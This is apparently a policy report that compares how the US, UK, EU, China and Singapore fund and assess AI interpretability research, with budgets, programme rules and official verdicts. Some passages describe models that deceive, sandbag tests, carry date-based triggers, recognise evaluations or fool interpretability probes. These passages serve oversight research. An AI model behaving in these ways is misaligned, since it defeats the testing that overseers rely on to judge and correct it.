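The *Science* article *How AI detectives are cracking open the black box of deep learning* (Voosen, 2017) put DARPA's planned spending on XAI at $70 million. That press figure dates from the programme's first months, and the agency's final spending may have differed. Oregon State University announced that its team would receive $6.5 million over four years. If the $70 million is right and was spread over four years, XAI cost about $17.5 million a year, or 1.6% of the $1.1 billion the government counted as unclassified AI research in 2015.

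User studies took up much of the effort. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, many of them online.

An Oregon State experiment from the programme had mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, had 124 people with no AI training watch a program play a simple strategy game. Some participants saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the program's choices, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program measurably better than the group that saw neither. But seeing both took a lot of mental effort, and in some situations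 that group predicted the program's next move worse than everyone else.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their retrospective on the whole programme. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. The retrospective concludes that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues had managed or evaluated the programme, so they had some reason to be generous, which makes the limits they report more credible.

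Good results in the user studies don't establish that an explanation is faithful, because a person may perform better with an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached its output. The third of NIST's 2021 principles, that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's process, therefore requires a different test.

A small part of XAI's money did reach research on the internals of models. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges support from the programme. The researchers found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees, and when they switched those units off, the network drew the same kinds of outdoor scenes with fewer trees. Researchers would now call this mechanistic interpretability, but DARPA paid for it as explainable AI.

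### NSF and access to model internals

David Bau later moved to Northeastern University, where he leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF awarded the project $9 million in 2024. Running the largest open-weight models takes more specialised chips than most university groups can afford, so NDIF keeps such models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the activations at chosen layers, sends it to NDIF and gets the results back. Researchers can therefore run experiments like Tripathy and Buckmann's, which used a 12-billion-parameter model, on much larger models.

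Unlike XAI's teams, NDIF is not required to produce explanations for ordinary users. The award pays for equipment, software and staff, and its value depends on what other researchers do with them. NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of models whose parameters companies keep private, which include most frontier models.

NSF also makes many smaller grants, and their titles are a poor guide to their content. AI Analytics' *Explainability and reproducibility in AI-powered science* reproduces the record of a $270,000 grant to Stanford University, running from September 2026 to August 2029. The grant pays for statistical methods that let scientists draw sound conclusions from data they have used more than once, with applications to interactions between genes. Anyone totalling NSF grants by keyword would count it as explainability research, though it has little to do with why a neural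 network gives a particular answer.

The government also funds work related to interpretability under other names. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project funded by the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Researchers at Rutgers, Maryland and three other universities will try to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning. One of them, Soheil Feizi, hopes the work will help AI explain both what it predicts and how it reaches its conclusions. The project's title does not mention explainability or interpretability, so a keyword count of titles would miss it.

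### How AI Forge began

AI Forge is the programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack that the 2025 Action Plan called for. DARPA and NSF developed it in collaboration with CAISI, NIST's testing unit. The government has since renamed the unit, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems.

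In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published on 1 June in its report *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants. The report contains 15 challenges, five for each of the programme's three subjects. In its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised to revisit the list every six months.

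DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect national security problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. The National Science and Technology Council made a similar case for federal research in 2016. Companies nonetheless helped write the list, and DARPA hopes the results will persuade them to invest in the same subjects. Their involvement should keep the problems realistic, but it also gives them influence over publicly funded research that they may profit from, although the universities are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

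### What counts as interpretability in AI Forge

DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". This is much broader than the study of a model's internals. The five interpretability challenges in the June report are:

1. **Causal methods.** Researchers should find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress, so that operators can predict, explain and audit the model.
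2. **Black-box analysis of long failures.** They should trace a failure that appears only after many steps, without access to the model's internals.
3. **Automated interpretability.** They should build systems that produce explanations for different users, covering text, images, audio and sensor data, and check continuously that the explanations are faithful.
4. **Interpretability of agents.** An agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and updates a memory. Researchers should make it possible to tell why it took a whole sequence of actions.
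5. **Evaluation of AI-made science.** They should find ways to judge scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise.

Suppose an agent manages spare parts for an air base over several weeks. It misreads a message on the second day and orders the wrong engine parts on the twentieth. Under the first challenge, an investigator would look inside the network for the computation that produced the misreading. Under the second, the investigator would have only the agent's messages and actions, and might rerun the sequence with the early message changed to see whether the bad order disappeared. An accident inquiry could use both methods, but only the second, black-box method would work on a model that a company rents out without sharing its parameters.

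The fifth challenge is further from the usual meaning of interpretability. If an AI system proposes a new material, chemists can test the material without knowing how the system came up with it. DARPA wants reliable evaluators, expert judgement and evidence that other scientists can check. These are useful to fund, but they help establish whether a result is true, while interpretability research studies what produced it.

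DARPA's causal challenge comes closest to providing the measure of success that earlier federal strategies lacked. The challenge is to develop methods that let operators accurately predict a model's behaviour. According to the report, researchers should prove their methods on benchmarks relevant to military missions, but it sets no passing score.

Limited access to models may also constrain this part of the programme. DARPA promises university researchers frontier-scale computing and models. Guidance for the first cycle tells them to use cloud services and to estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Credits usually buy use of a model through a company's service, which doesn't expose the model's activations. Researchers who need to see inside a model may therefore have to use open-weight models, unless companies give them special access.

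### The money and the selection process

On the same day as the report, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their relevant skills. This request for information was not a call for proposals and offered no money, but it gave the expected size of a project as $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for up to a year, with several awards in each year of the programme. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses by the 22 June deadline.

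For the first cycle, the organisers set a lower cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, on the website that the company GovSignals runs for the programme. The cap excludes computing hardware and cloud services, for which the organisers set no fixed limit, so the full cost of a project could be considerably higher, especially for research on large models.

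Selection works as follows:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers it, sends members the call for abstracts.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the forum's Governing Council.
3. The council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day and, after hearing them, picks the winners.
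4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Under the one-abstract rule, a university that submits an idea on control can't also submit one on interpretability in the same cycle, though its researchers may join another university's team. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Projects last twelve months, which is short for basic research, and DARPA presents them as fast and high-risk. That schedule probably suits teams adapting an existing method better than teams trying to build a theory of how networks compute.

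A total for AI Forge appeared only in October, when a Department of War release announced a memorandum of understanding with NSF. The release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of joint interest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* dates the release to 8 October and also calls AI Forge a $40 million initiative.

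The release does not state over how many years the agencies would spend the $40 million, how they would divide the cost, or whether Congress has already appropriated the money. The memorandum makes cooperation subject to each agency's available resources, so the $40 million is only an announced figure. It would pay for 26 projects at the first-cycle cap, with almost nothing left for computing or administration, or 13 projects at $3 million each. An even split among the three original subjects would give interpretability about $13 million, but DARPA's documents don't set one.

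### No awards by late November 2026

Granted AI, a commercial listing of grants, gives a deadline of 24 August 2026, apparently for the first cycle. By the end of that month, GovSignals' *AI Forge* described the cycle as closed. At that time, the programme's site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. A participating university had joined the forum and could compete, so the figure measures interest rather than funding.

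DARPA's programme page named no winners in late October. A month later GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* included a new research agenda for a second cycle, but still no awards. It also listed 23 October, by then a month past, as the date the next schedule would appear. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them, since negotiating subcontracts takes time. Sixteen months after the Action Plan called for the programme, the public record showed only that it had held a competition.

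The second-cycle agenda is narrower in one respect. DARPA moved the checking of AI-made science out of interpretability and into a fourth subject, AI assurance, which implicitly accepts that it had been an odd fit. Interpretability now has two challenges out of nine:

- predicting failures as they emerge;
- establishing what caused a failure and how to correct it.

A team could meet either without studying a model's internals, for instance by monitoring an agent's actions and rerunning its decisions under altered conditions. Awards under this heading, once made, could therefore fund a lot of research on internals or none.

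### Comparison with other federal AI spending

There is no official total for federal funding of interpretability research, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The closest figures are for related programmes, and several of those are also announced amounts.

| Programme | Sum | Stage | Interpretability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI, 2017–2021 | About $70 million | Planned, according to the press in 2017; DARPA then made awards | The programme's purpose, mostly for users |
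| NDIF, from 2024 | $9 million | Awarded | Access to model internals |
| AI Forge, from 2026 | $40 million | Announced | One of three subjects, later one of four |
| Rutgers-led reasoning project, five years | $7.5 million | Awarded, with later years conditional | Part of the aim |
| DARPA's AI Next campaign, from 2018 | More than $2 billion | Invested, according to DARPA | One of several techniques |
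| NSF's contribution to Ai2's open models | $75 million | Announced | Not a stated purpose |
| Genesis Mission, 12 second-phase projects | $159 million | Announced | Not a stated purpose |
| Programmable Cloud Laboratories | $200 million | Planned from fiscal 2028 | Not a stated purpose |

The AI Next figure comes from DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, which lists explanation and assurance among the techniques in more than 30 programmes. XAI's reported $70 million would be at most 3.5% of the AI Next figure, even if DARPA counted all of it in the total.

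Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, will use NSF's money and another $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia to build open models for science, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, NVIDIA Back Ai2 in Development of Open-Source AI Models*. The NSF money alone is almost twice the announced total for AI Forge. Some of that spending could help interpretability indirectly, because researchers can examine open models in ways they can't examine private ones.

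The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific problems, is a useful comparison for the pace of AI Forge. President Trump launched it in November 2025, four months after the Action Plan. By July 2026 the department had made 278 awards, including five to the University of Wisconsin–Madison worth $500,000 to $750,000 each, according to UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports the later $159 million and a federal commitment of $5 billion to the wider mission. Slow federal contracting alone can't explain why AI Forge had no public awards, although AI Forge had to build its forum of companies, universities and agencies from nothing.

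AI Forge projects are not especially small by the standards of defence research. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that MURI, which also funds the Rutgers-led project, will give its 20 teams for 2026 an average of $7.5 million over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as AI Forge's first-cycle cap, not counting computing. The main difference is that a five-year team has time to train doctoral students and follow up a failed idea, though its later payments depend on progress and future appropriations.

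Federal spending on interpretability could be larger than the labelled programmes suggest, because agencies also pay for it through general AI grants and the published figures leave out any classified work. In AI Forge, universities will be subcontractors to Riverside Research, so a public record of the main contract may not show how much of the money went to interpretability. Records of project-level awards, with each team's challenge, budget and computing allowance, would show that.

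## How do other governments treat interpretability in their plans and research budgets?

Outside the United States, the meaning of interpretability depends more on the government body than on the country. Britain's data protection regulator, the EU's ethics advisers and Singapore's privacy authority want explanations that people can use. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to look inside models to catch deception. China's main science foundation hopes that understanding deep learning will help scientists build better systems, while a Chinese standards committee treats opacity as a safety risk. The British institute and the Chinese foundation both have research budgets but spend much of the money on other subjects.

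### Explaining decisions in the United Kingdom

In May 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, jointly issued *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance advises organisations that use AI to make or help make decisions about people. Its key word is "explain", and the explanation goes to the person affected, whom the guidance calls the "decision recipient".

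*Explaining AI in practice*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, describes six types of explanation. One, the rationale, covers why the system reached its decision. The others cover who is responsible, which data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the wider impact. A bank could therefore tell a refused loan applicant a good deal without knowing anything about the internals of its model. For "black box" systems, the guidance recommends supplementary tools that extract elements of the model's workings. These tools include post-hoc methods such as SHAP, so errors in those methods could lead the bank to give the applicant the wrong reasons.

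The government had promised the guidance in its AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry. The guidance is not a statutory code of practice, according to *The basics of explaining AI* by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, though data protection law applies to the same decisions. It came with no research programme. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

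ICO officials defended the work as a way to earn public trust. When the draft went out for consultation, Simon McDougall, the regulator's director of technology, argued that people who don't understand a technology may come to doubt it (National Technology News, *ICO Alan Turing Institute AI Guidance Consultation*). In *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, Hackston (2021) cited an estimate that AI could raise British GDP by 10% to 22% by 2030, and argued that the country would get those benefits only where people trusted organisations to use their information fairly. DARPA's aim in XAI, the right degree of trust, was more careful, because a clear but inaccurate explanation can also win trust.

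### Looking for deception

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, uses "interpretability" to mean research on the internals of AI models. Its *Interpretability*, which lists four groups of problems for outside researchers, gives the purpose as "Access internal mechanisms to spot deception."

- **Lie detection.** Researchers can train a probe to recognise activations that accompany false statements. AISI asks whether such a probe tracks what the model believes or only what the model takes the user to believe. It also asks how far detectors lose their value if a company trains its models against them.
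- **Methods for future models.** Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and have known faults. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it, and this may fail if later models do their reasoning without writing words.
- **Interventions.** Changing the activations might make a model more truthful, or stop it recognising that it is being tested. AISI writes that nobody has yet shown any of these methods to be a reliable, central technique.
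- **Finding bad contexts.** Researchers would use information inside the model to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

The last group would be useful if, for example, a model behaved well during testing and misbehaved only when it saw a date after its release. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a tester happened to try a later date. If researchers could recover the trigger from the network, the developer could train the behaviour away before release. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* gives another advantage of this problem, which is that it sets a goal for interpretability short of decompiling a whole neural network.

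AISI also does its own research on model internals, including whether probes can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Its researchers consider it essential to compare such methods with ones that use only the model's text and behaviour, since each may work better in different situations. American strategies have not included such a comparison.

### The Alignment Project

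AISI's main grant fund is the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 grants in February 2026, seven months after its launch. By then the fund had reached £27 million and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The average award is about £450,000. AI Forge has not yet announced its first awards.

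Interpretability was only one of at least 11 priority areas. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists it with cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and others. AISI's announcement gives no sum for each area, and none of the three projects it describes takes a trained network apart:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.
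- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the incentives and rules around AI systems.
- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

LawZero's project comes closest to interpretability, but it relies on written reasoning, which may not match the underlying computation. AISI chose the three projects to show the range of the portfolio, so they don't show how much of the £27 million went to research on model internals.

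Some of the fund's money comes from companies and from outside Britain. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Anthropic are among the other backers. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also support the fund, which makes it one of the few programmes through which several governments back interpretability research.

In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified the spending much as the ICO had justified its guidance. He called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research tackles it. AISI's scientists write about deception and loss of control. Both can be good reasons to fund the research, but a minister who mainly wants adoption might accept evidence of safety that AISI's researchers would think too weak.

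The fund's future is uncertain. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said new applications were expected in summer 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Explicability in the European Union

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, and the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following year. Its word was "explicability", one of four ethical principles in the guidelines. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, the principle requires people to be able to understand and challenge a system in three respects:

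- its capabilities;
- the purpose those capabilities serve;
- how and why it reaches its decisions.

The experts distinguished technical explainability, meaning that people can understand and trace the system's decisions, from a wider kind that includes the reasons for its design. A bank might meet the technical requirement by showing which inputs lowered an applicant's score, and the wider one by also explaining why it decided to automate lending. Explanations should suit the recipient, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. When a system's workings are hard to explain directly, indirect measures such as a simpler stand-in model may serve instead. The need for explanation rises with the risk. Most of this concerns explanations for users and affected people. Research on the internals of networks could help with the technical part, but the experts did not require it.

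The guidelines were non-binding and provided no funding. Explainability had a smaller place in the Commission's strategy papers. Its first AI strategy, in 2018, treated explainability as a general aim connected with trust and the reduction of bias. According to Nannini and colleagues, the 2020 White Paper, which set out plans for coordinating research across member states, barely mentions explainability, and then only in connection with the outcomes of deep learning.

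The EU funds research through its Horizon programmes. In 2024 Horizon Europe opened a call titled "Explainable and Robust AI", which covered both explainability and resistance to errors and attack. A funded project may focus more on either, so the title alone doesn't show how much explainability research the EU funded. The EU set binding duties separately, in the AI Act.

### China's search for better methods

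China's State Council, the country's cabinet, made interpretability a research goal in its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The part on basic theory calls for AI with 高可解释性 ("high interpretability") and a strong ability to generalise, meaning to work well on cases unlike its training data. The passage presents interpretability as a property of better AI and does not mention a person's right to an explanation.

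The Ministry of Science and Technology runs a major project to carry out the plan. The ministry's 2022 call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, budgeted 472 million yuan for 16 tasks under five headings: basic theory, AI for science, common technologies, supporting hardware and software, and applications. Interpretability is not in any of the headings. A draft the ministry had circulated included a task on 可解释 ("explainable") theories of learning, but it was about how pupils learn. Researchers were to build readable models of how children think and feel and to predict the children's results with at least 85% accuracy.

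In its 2020 call for exploratory research, *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索*, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) described AI based on deep neural networks as having 不可解释性 ("unexplainability"). NSFC asked researchers to remove this bottleneck with ideas from the science of complex systems, and to apply the results in fields such as the clean use of coal and oil.

A larger programme followed, called "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods". In its 2022 guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, NSFC said it aimed to stop deep learning from being "black-box algorithms" (黑箱算法) by combining learning with explicit rules. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 guides omit that sentence but still list "poor explainability" (可解释性差) among deep learning's basic problems.

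The Chinese word doesn't settle whether NSFC means explanations for users or research on internals. The translator of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) notes that 可解释性 can mean "explainable" or "interpretable". The programme's three core problems are a better guide:

1. **Principles of deep learning.** Researchers should explain mathematically why networks learn, how far their results generalise, and how training depends on the settings that engineers choose.
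2. **New methods.** They should combine rules with learning to build accurate, explainable systems that need less labelled data.
3. **Science.** They should apply these methods to problems in physics, chemistry, biology and other fields.

The principles could explain why a network of a given size predicts repayment well for new borrowers, without showing why it refused a particular loan applicant. The new methods might help her more, because a system that applied explicit rules about debt and income could report which one she had failed. NSFC's work is closer to research on model internals than to explanations for users, but much of it is general theory, fairly far from the search for particular features and circuits.

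The heading covers a broad range of topics each year. In its *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), NSFC asked for ways past the "unexplainable" character of neural networks, as well as for privacy-preserving computation and solvers for differential equations. In 2025, four of the 17 topics mentioned explainable or interpretable methods, including a diagnostic model for rare diseases. One of the other 13 covered the mechanisms behind large models' chain-of-thought reasoning. In NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), only one of 11 topic descriptions, on scientific imaging, used the word 可解释. Other topics included the design of fusion reactors, a data platform run by AI agents, and aircraft and rocket engines.

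NSFC states how many grants it plans to award and roughly how large they will be, so the programme's size can be estimated. The sums cover direct costs over three or four years.

| Year of guide | Planned grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 of 0.8 million yuan; 6–8 of 3 million | 34–44 million yuan |
| 2025 | 15 of 0.4 million; 6 of 3 million; 3 of 8–12 million | 48–60 million yuan |
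| 2026 | 5 of 2 million; 4 of 3–5 million | 22–30 million yuan |

At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 round was worth about $7 million to $8 million and the 2026 round $3 million to $4 million. Research costs less in China, so the money buys more than the dollar figures suggest, but both rounds are still small compared with the reported cost of DARPA's XAI. The 2026 round is about half the size of the 2025 round and has no small exploratory grants. The programme may be nearing its end, since the foundation now prefers a few larger projects that draw earlier work together.

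One of NSFC's 2026 topics requires researchers to explain why models improve predictably as they grow, why training sometimes becomes unstable, and when networks memorise instead of reasoning. They must test their findings on models with at least a billion parameters. They must then use the theory to design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and show that it beats the standard design of today's language models. NSFC presents the whole programme as support for China's leading position in international scientific competition, which is similar to the reason the White House gave in its 2027 budget memorandum.

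### Opacity as a safety risk in China

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gave a different reason for improving explainability. It listed 可解释性差, the same "poor explainability" that NSFC wanted to fix, among the risks that come from models themselves. The committee reasoned that deep learning inference works as a black or grey box, so people may be unable to predict an output, correct a fault quickly or trace who is responsible. It advised developers to keep improving explainability and predictability.

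This resembles the argument in the American Action Plan, but the committee cared about accountability as well as prediction. A September 2025 revision added a principle on trustworthy use and 防范失控 ("preventing loss of control"). The framework is non-binding and gives no money to researchers. Developers would have to pay for the improvements themselves or draw on programmes with other aims, such as NSFC's.

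### Singapore's allowance for what nobody can explain

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, which its data protection authority published in 2019 and revised in 2020, asks organisations to make AI-assisted decisions "explainable, transparent and fair". "Explainable" here refers to explanations for customers and others affected by the decisions. Where the technology makes an explanation impractical, an organisation can instead document that the system gives repeatable results.

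That concession helps companies that use neural networks, but it replaces an explanation with a test. A lending system that wrongly refuses the same applicant every time would pass. The framework is voluntary and has no research budget. The authority addressed it to companies using existing AI products.

### Safety, trust and better models compared

| Text or programme | Word | Meaning | Main purpose | Money or institution |
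|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance on explaining decisions, 2020 | Explain | Explanations for affected people | Public trust | ICO and Turing Institute; no research fund |
| UK AISI's agenda and grants, from 2023 | Interpretability | Research on internals | Safety | £27 million for alignment as a whole |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Explicability | Mostly explanations for people | Public trust | None; Horizon funds research separately |
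| China's national plan, 2017 | 高可解释性 (high interpretability) | A property of AI methods | Better models | Ministry project, with no heading for the subject |
| NSFC programme, from 2022 | 可解释 (explainable or interpretable) | Theory and new methods | Better models, science | 22–60 million yuan in the rounds above |
| China's safety framework, 2024 | 可解释性差 (poor explainability) | Opacity of models | Safety, accountability | None |
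| Singapore's model framework, 2019 | Explainable | Explanations for affected people | Public trust | None |

The texts that treat explanation as a condition of public trust come with no research funding. They were written by regulators and advisers, who usually work by advising organisations and who assumed that a bank or hospital could produce an adequate explanation with existing methods. That assumption is reasonable for a scorecard but doubtful for a large language model. The gap between guidance and research is clearest in the UK, where the ICO's guidance depends on explanations reflecting how a system works, while AISI funds research on whether anyone can work that out for a large network. AISI's listed problems concern deception and hidden capabilities, so its grants may do little for people affected by ordinary decisions.

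The British and Chinese safety texts also address different failures. AISI's researchers are concerned about a model that conceals what it knows or intends, so they want evidence from its internals that its words can't supply. TC260's argument applies equally to a model that simply makes mistakes. A company could address most of the committee's concern with good records and a way to correct errors, but neither would expose a model that was deceiving its testers.

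NSFC judges the research by whether it produces better systems. Its 2026 architecture project could succeed by that measure if the new design outperforms the old one, even if nobody could explain any output of either. AISI's comparison of probes with ordinary testing tests interpretability more directly, but only on the question of whether a model is hiding something.

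## How mature do official scientific assessments say interpretability research is?

Scientists who have assessed AI for governments since 2024 agree that interpretability research is useful in principle but immature. Researchers can find meaningful structure inside a model, but they cannot reliably explain why it produced a particular output. By 2026 the assessors also reported that companies had begun using the methods on their most advanced models, but the assessors had become less sure that the methods reveal anything simpler tests would miss.

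Strategies and funding calls show what governments hope for, so an official checking whether interpretability research works would go to a scientific assessment, which collects the evidence. The two main series are the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel is nominated by about 30 governments, and the Singapore Consensus, which sets research priorities. DARPA also briefly assessed the research in its 2026 list of AI Forge problems.

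### The 2024 interim report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later. Its summary told policymakers that techniques for explaining any given output were "severely limited".

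That phrase covers only explanations of particular outputs. Later chapters of the assessment judged other kinds of interpretability with varying confidence. They credited the field with some practical successes, since researchers had used interpretations to find vulnerabilities, including networks that relied on accidental patterns in their training data. But the tools were "not consistently competitive with simpler techniques for many tasks yet", and different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same output. The assessment rated mechanistic interpretability lower, because it had not yet been useful and competitive in practical applications and its most thorough studies covered very small networks doing very simple tasks. The assessment also reported that experts disagreed on whether current methods could help in rigorous assessments of a model.

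They also cited a survey of explanation tools at dozens of companies, which found that developers used the tools while building models, but that the tools rarely gave end users the transparency promised in policies.

Much of the difficulty in assessing interpretability research is that researchers have no independent way to check their interpretations. If a researcher claims that a certain pattern of activations represents a model's intention to deceive, nobody can check the claim, because nobody knows independently what the model intends. Bengio and his colleagues proposed judging an interpretation by whether it helps with some other task. For example, the researcher could use the pattern to predict which of the model's next thousand answers will be false, then compare the results with the predictions of a program that reads only the answers. By this standard, a method can fail even if its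 interpretation isn't wrong, because a simpler method may do equally well. Most of the negative verdicts in later assessments rest on such comparisons.

### From "severely limited" to "cannot yet be reliably explained"

The first full edition, in January 2025, still described interpretability research as nascent. The team also began to publish shorter updates between editions. In the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) noted that governments and international organisations had set up only a few governance frameworks for general-purpose AI, and these focused largely on transparency and risk assessment.

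According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), model outputs "cannot yet be reliably explained". Unlike the 2024 phrase, which rated the techniques, this one rates the result, and "yet" leaves room for progress. The tone is milder, but the practical message to policymakers has hardly changed, because people still can't count on a correct explanation of why a model gave an answer.

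Two other changes in the 2026 edition affect interpretability more. The writers narrowed the scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers had argued that explanations could help to determine liability when an automated system wrongly harms or discriminates against someone. With the narrower scope, the writers have less reason to consider such people, for example a refused loan applicant.

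The writers also warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models exploit loopholes in evaluations and more often recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its answers during testing reveal little about how it will behave after release, but a method that reads its internals might detect that it has noticed. The need for interpretability therefore grew between 2024 and 2026, while the official rating of its methods barely changed.

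### The Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026

Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Each meeting led to a published document with a passage on mechanistic interpretability, and the two passages differ.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated, under the heading "Interpretability", that techniques for understanding a model's internals "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". It described the research frontier as developing scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines, the best results available from a model's inputs and outputs alone. A separate item on explainability warned that current tools, which trace a model's behaviour to features of its input, were often unreliable.

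Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July 2026. They renamed the section "Understanding system behavior and cognition" and dropped the sentence containing "uniquely". They also replaced the 2025 goal of building techniques that beat the baselines with a more cautious one, finding out "if and how" the techniques offer any practical advantage.

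In the section, an item on the cognitive science of models has replaced the one on explainability. Researchers in this field run experiments on a model's behaviour much as psychologists do with people. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this alternative will be enough for very strong assurances either.

The 2026 document also reports that some frontier developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, and that some use it to monitor models as they run. It cites company work for both uses, including a 2026 publication by Anthropic. This shows that the methods work well enough on very large models for companies to find them worthwhile. But if a company runs a probe alongside ten other checks, only a comparison with and without the probe could show whether it catches anything the others miss.

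The document lists "unique ways to identify and address manipulation, deception" among the advantages of these techniques, then states in the next line that it is unclear whether mechanistic interpretability offers unique practical value. Despite the apparent contradiction, both can be true. Only these methods examine a model's internals, but what they find may not yet change any decision about the model.

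### Whether the methods scale

In June 2026, DARPA wrote in the AI Forge list that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". DARPA meant that experts can't keep producing explanations case by case as models grow and their uses multiply. Automating the work might produce fluent but false explanations that people trust too much. DARPA added that many methods provide only correlations, and it described research on causes as promising but still at the stage of academic proofs of concept.

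Taken literally, DARPA's sentence is too strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey of the field, dates the first extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to 2024 and counts probes among the scalable methods for monitoring. DARPA's verdict is more accurate about detailed accounts of how a model reached a decision, which are what a military operator would want. DARPA was also seeking proposals on this problem, so it had a reason to stress what was missing. It judged the tools for controlling AI the same way.

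Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six strands and rate each for scalability and for resistance to deception by the model under study. Research that aims to understand a network completely rates low on scalability and high on resistance. Automated interpretability, in which language models write the explanations, rates medium on scalability and low on resistance. Training models to explain themselves rates high on scalability and low on resistance. An agency that chose the most scalable method would therefore get one that a deceptive model could fool more easily.

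They also suggest that regulators treat an explanation written by a language model as a hypothesis that provides only weak evidence until a person or a causal test has checked it. Regulators should repeat the analysis whenever a developer trains the model further.

### Researchers' own verdicts

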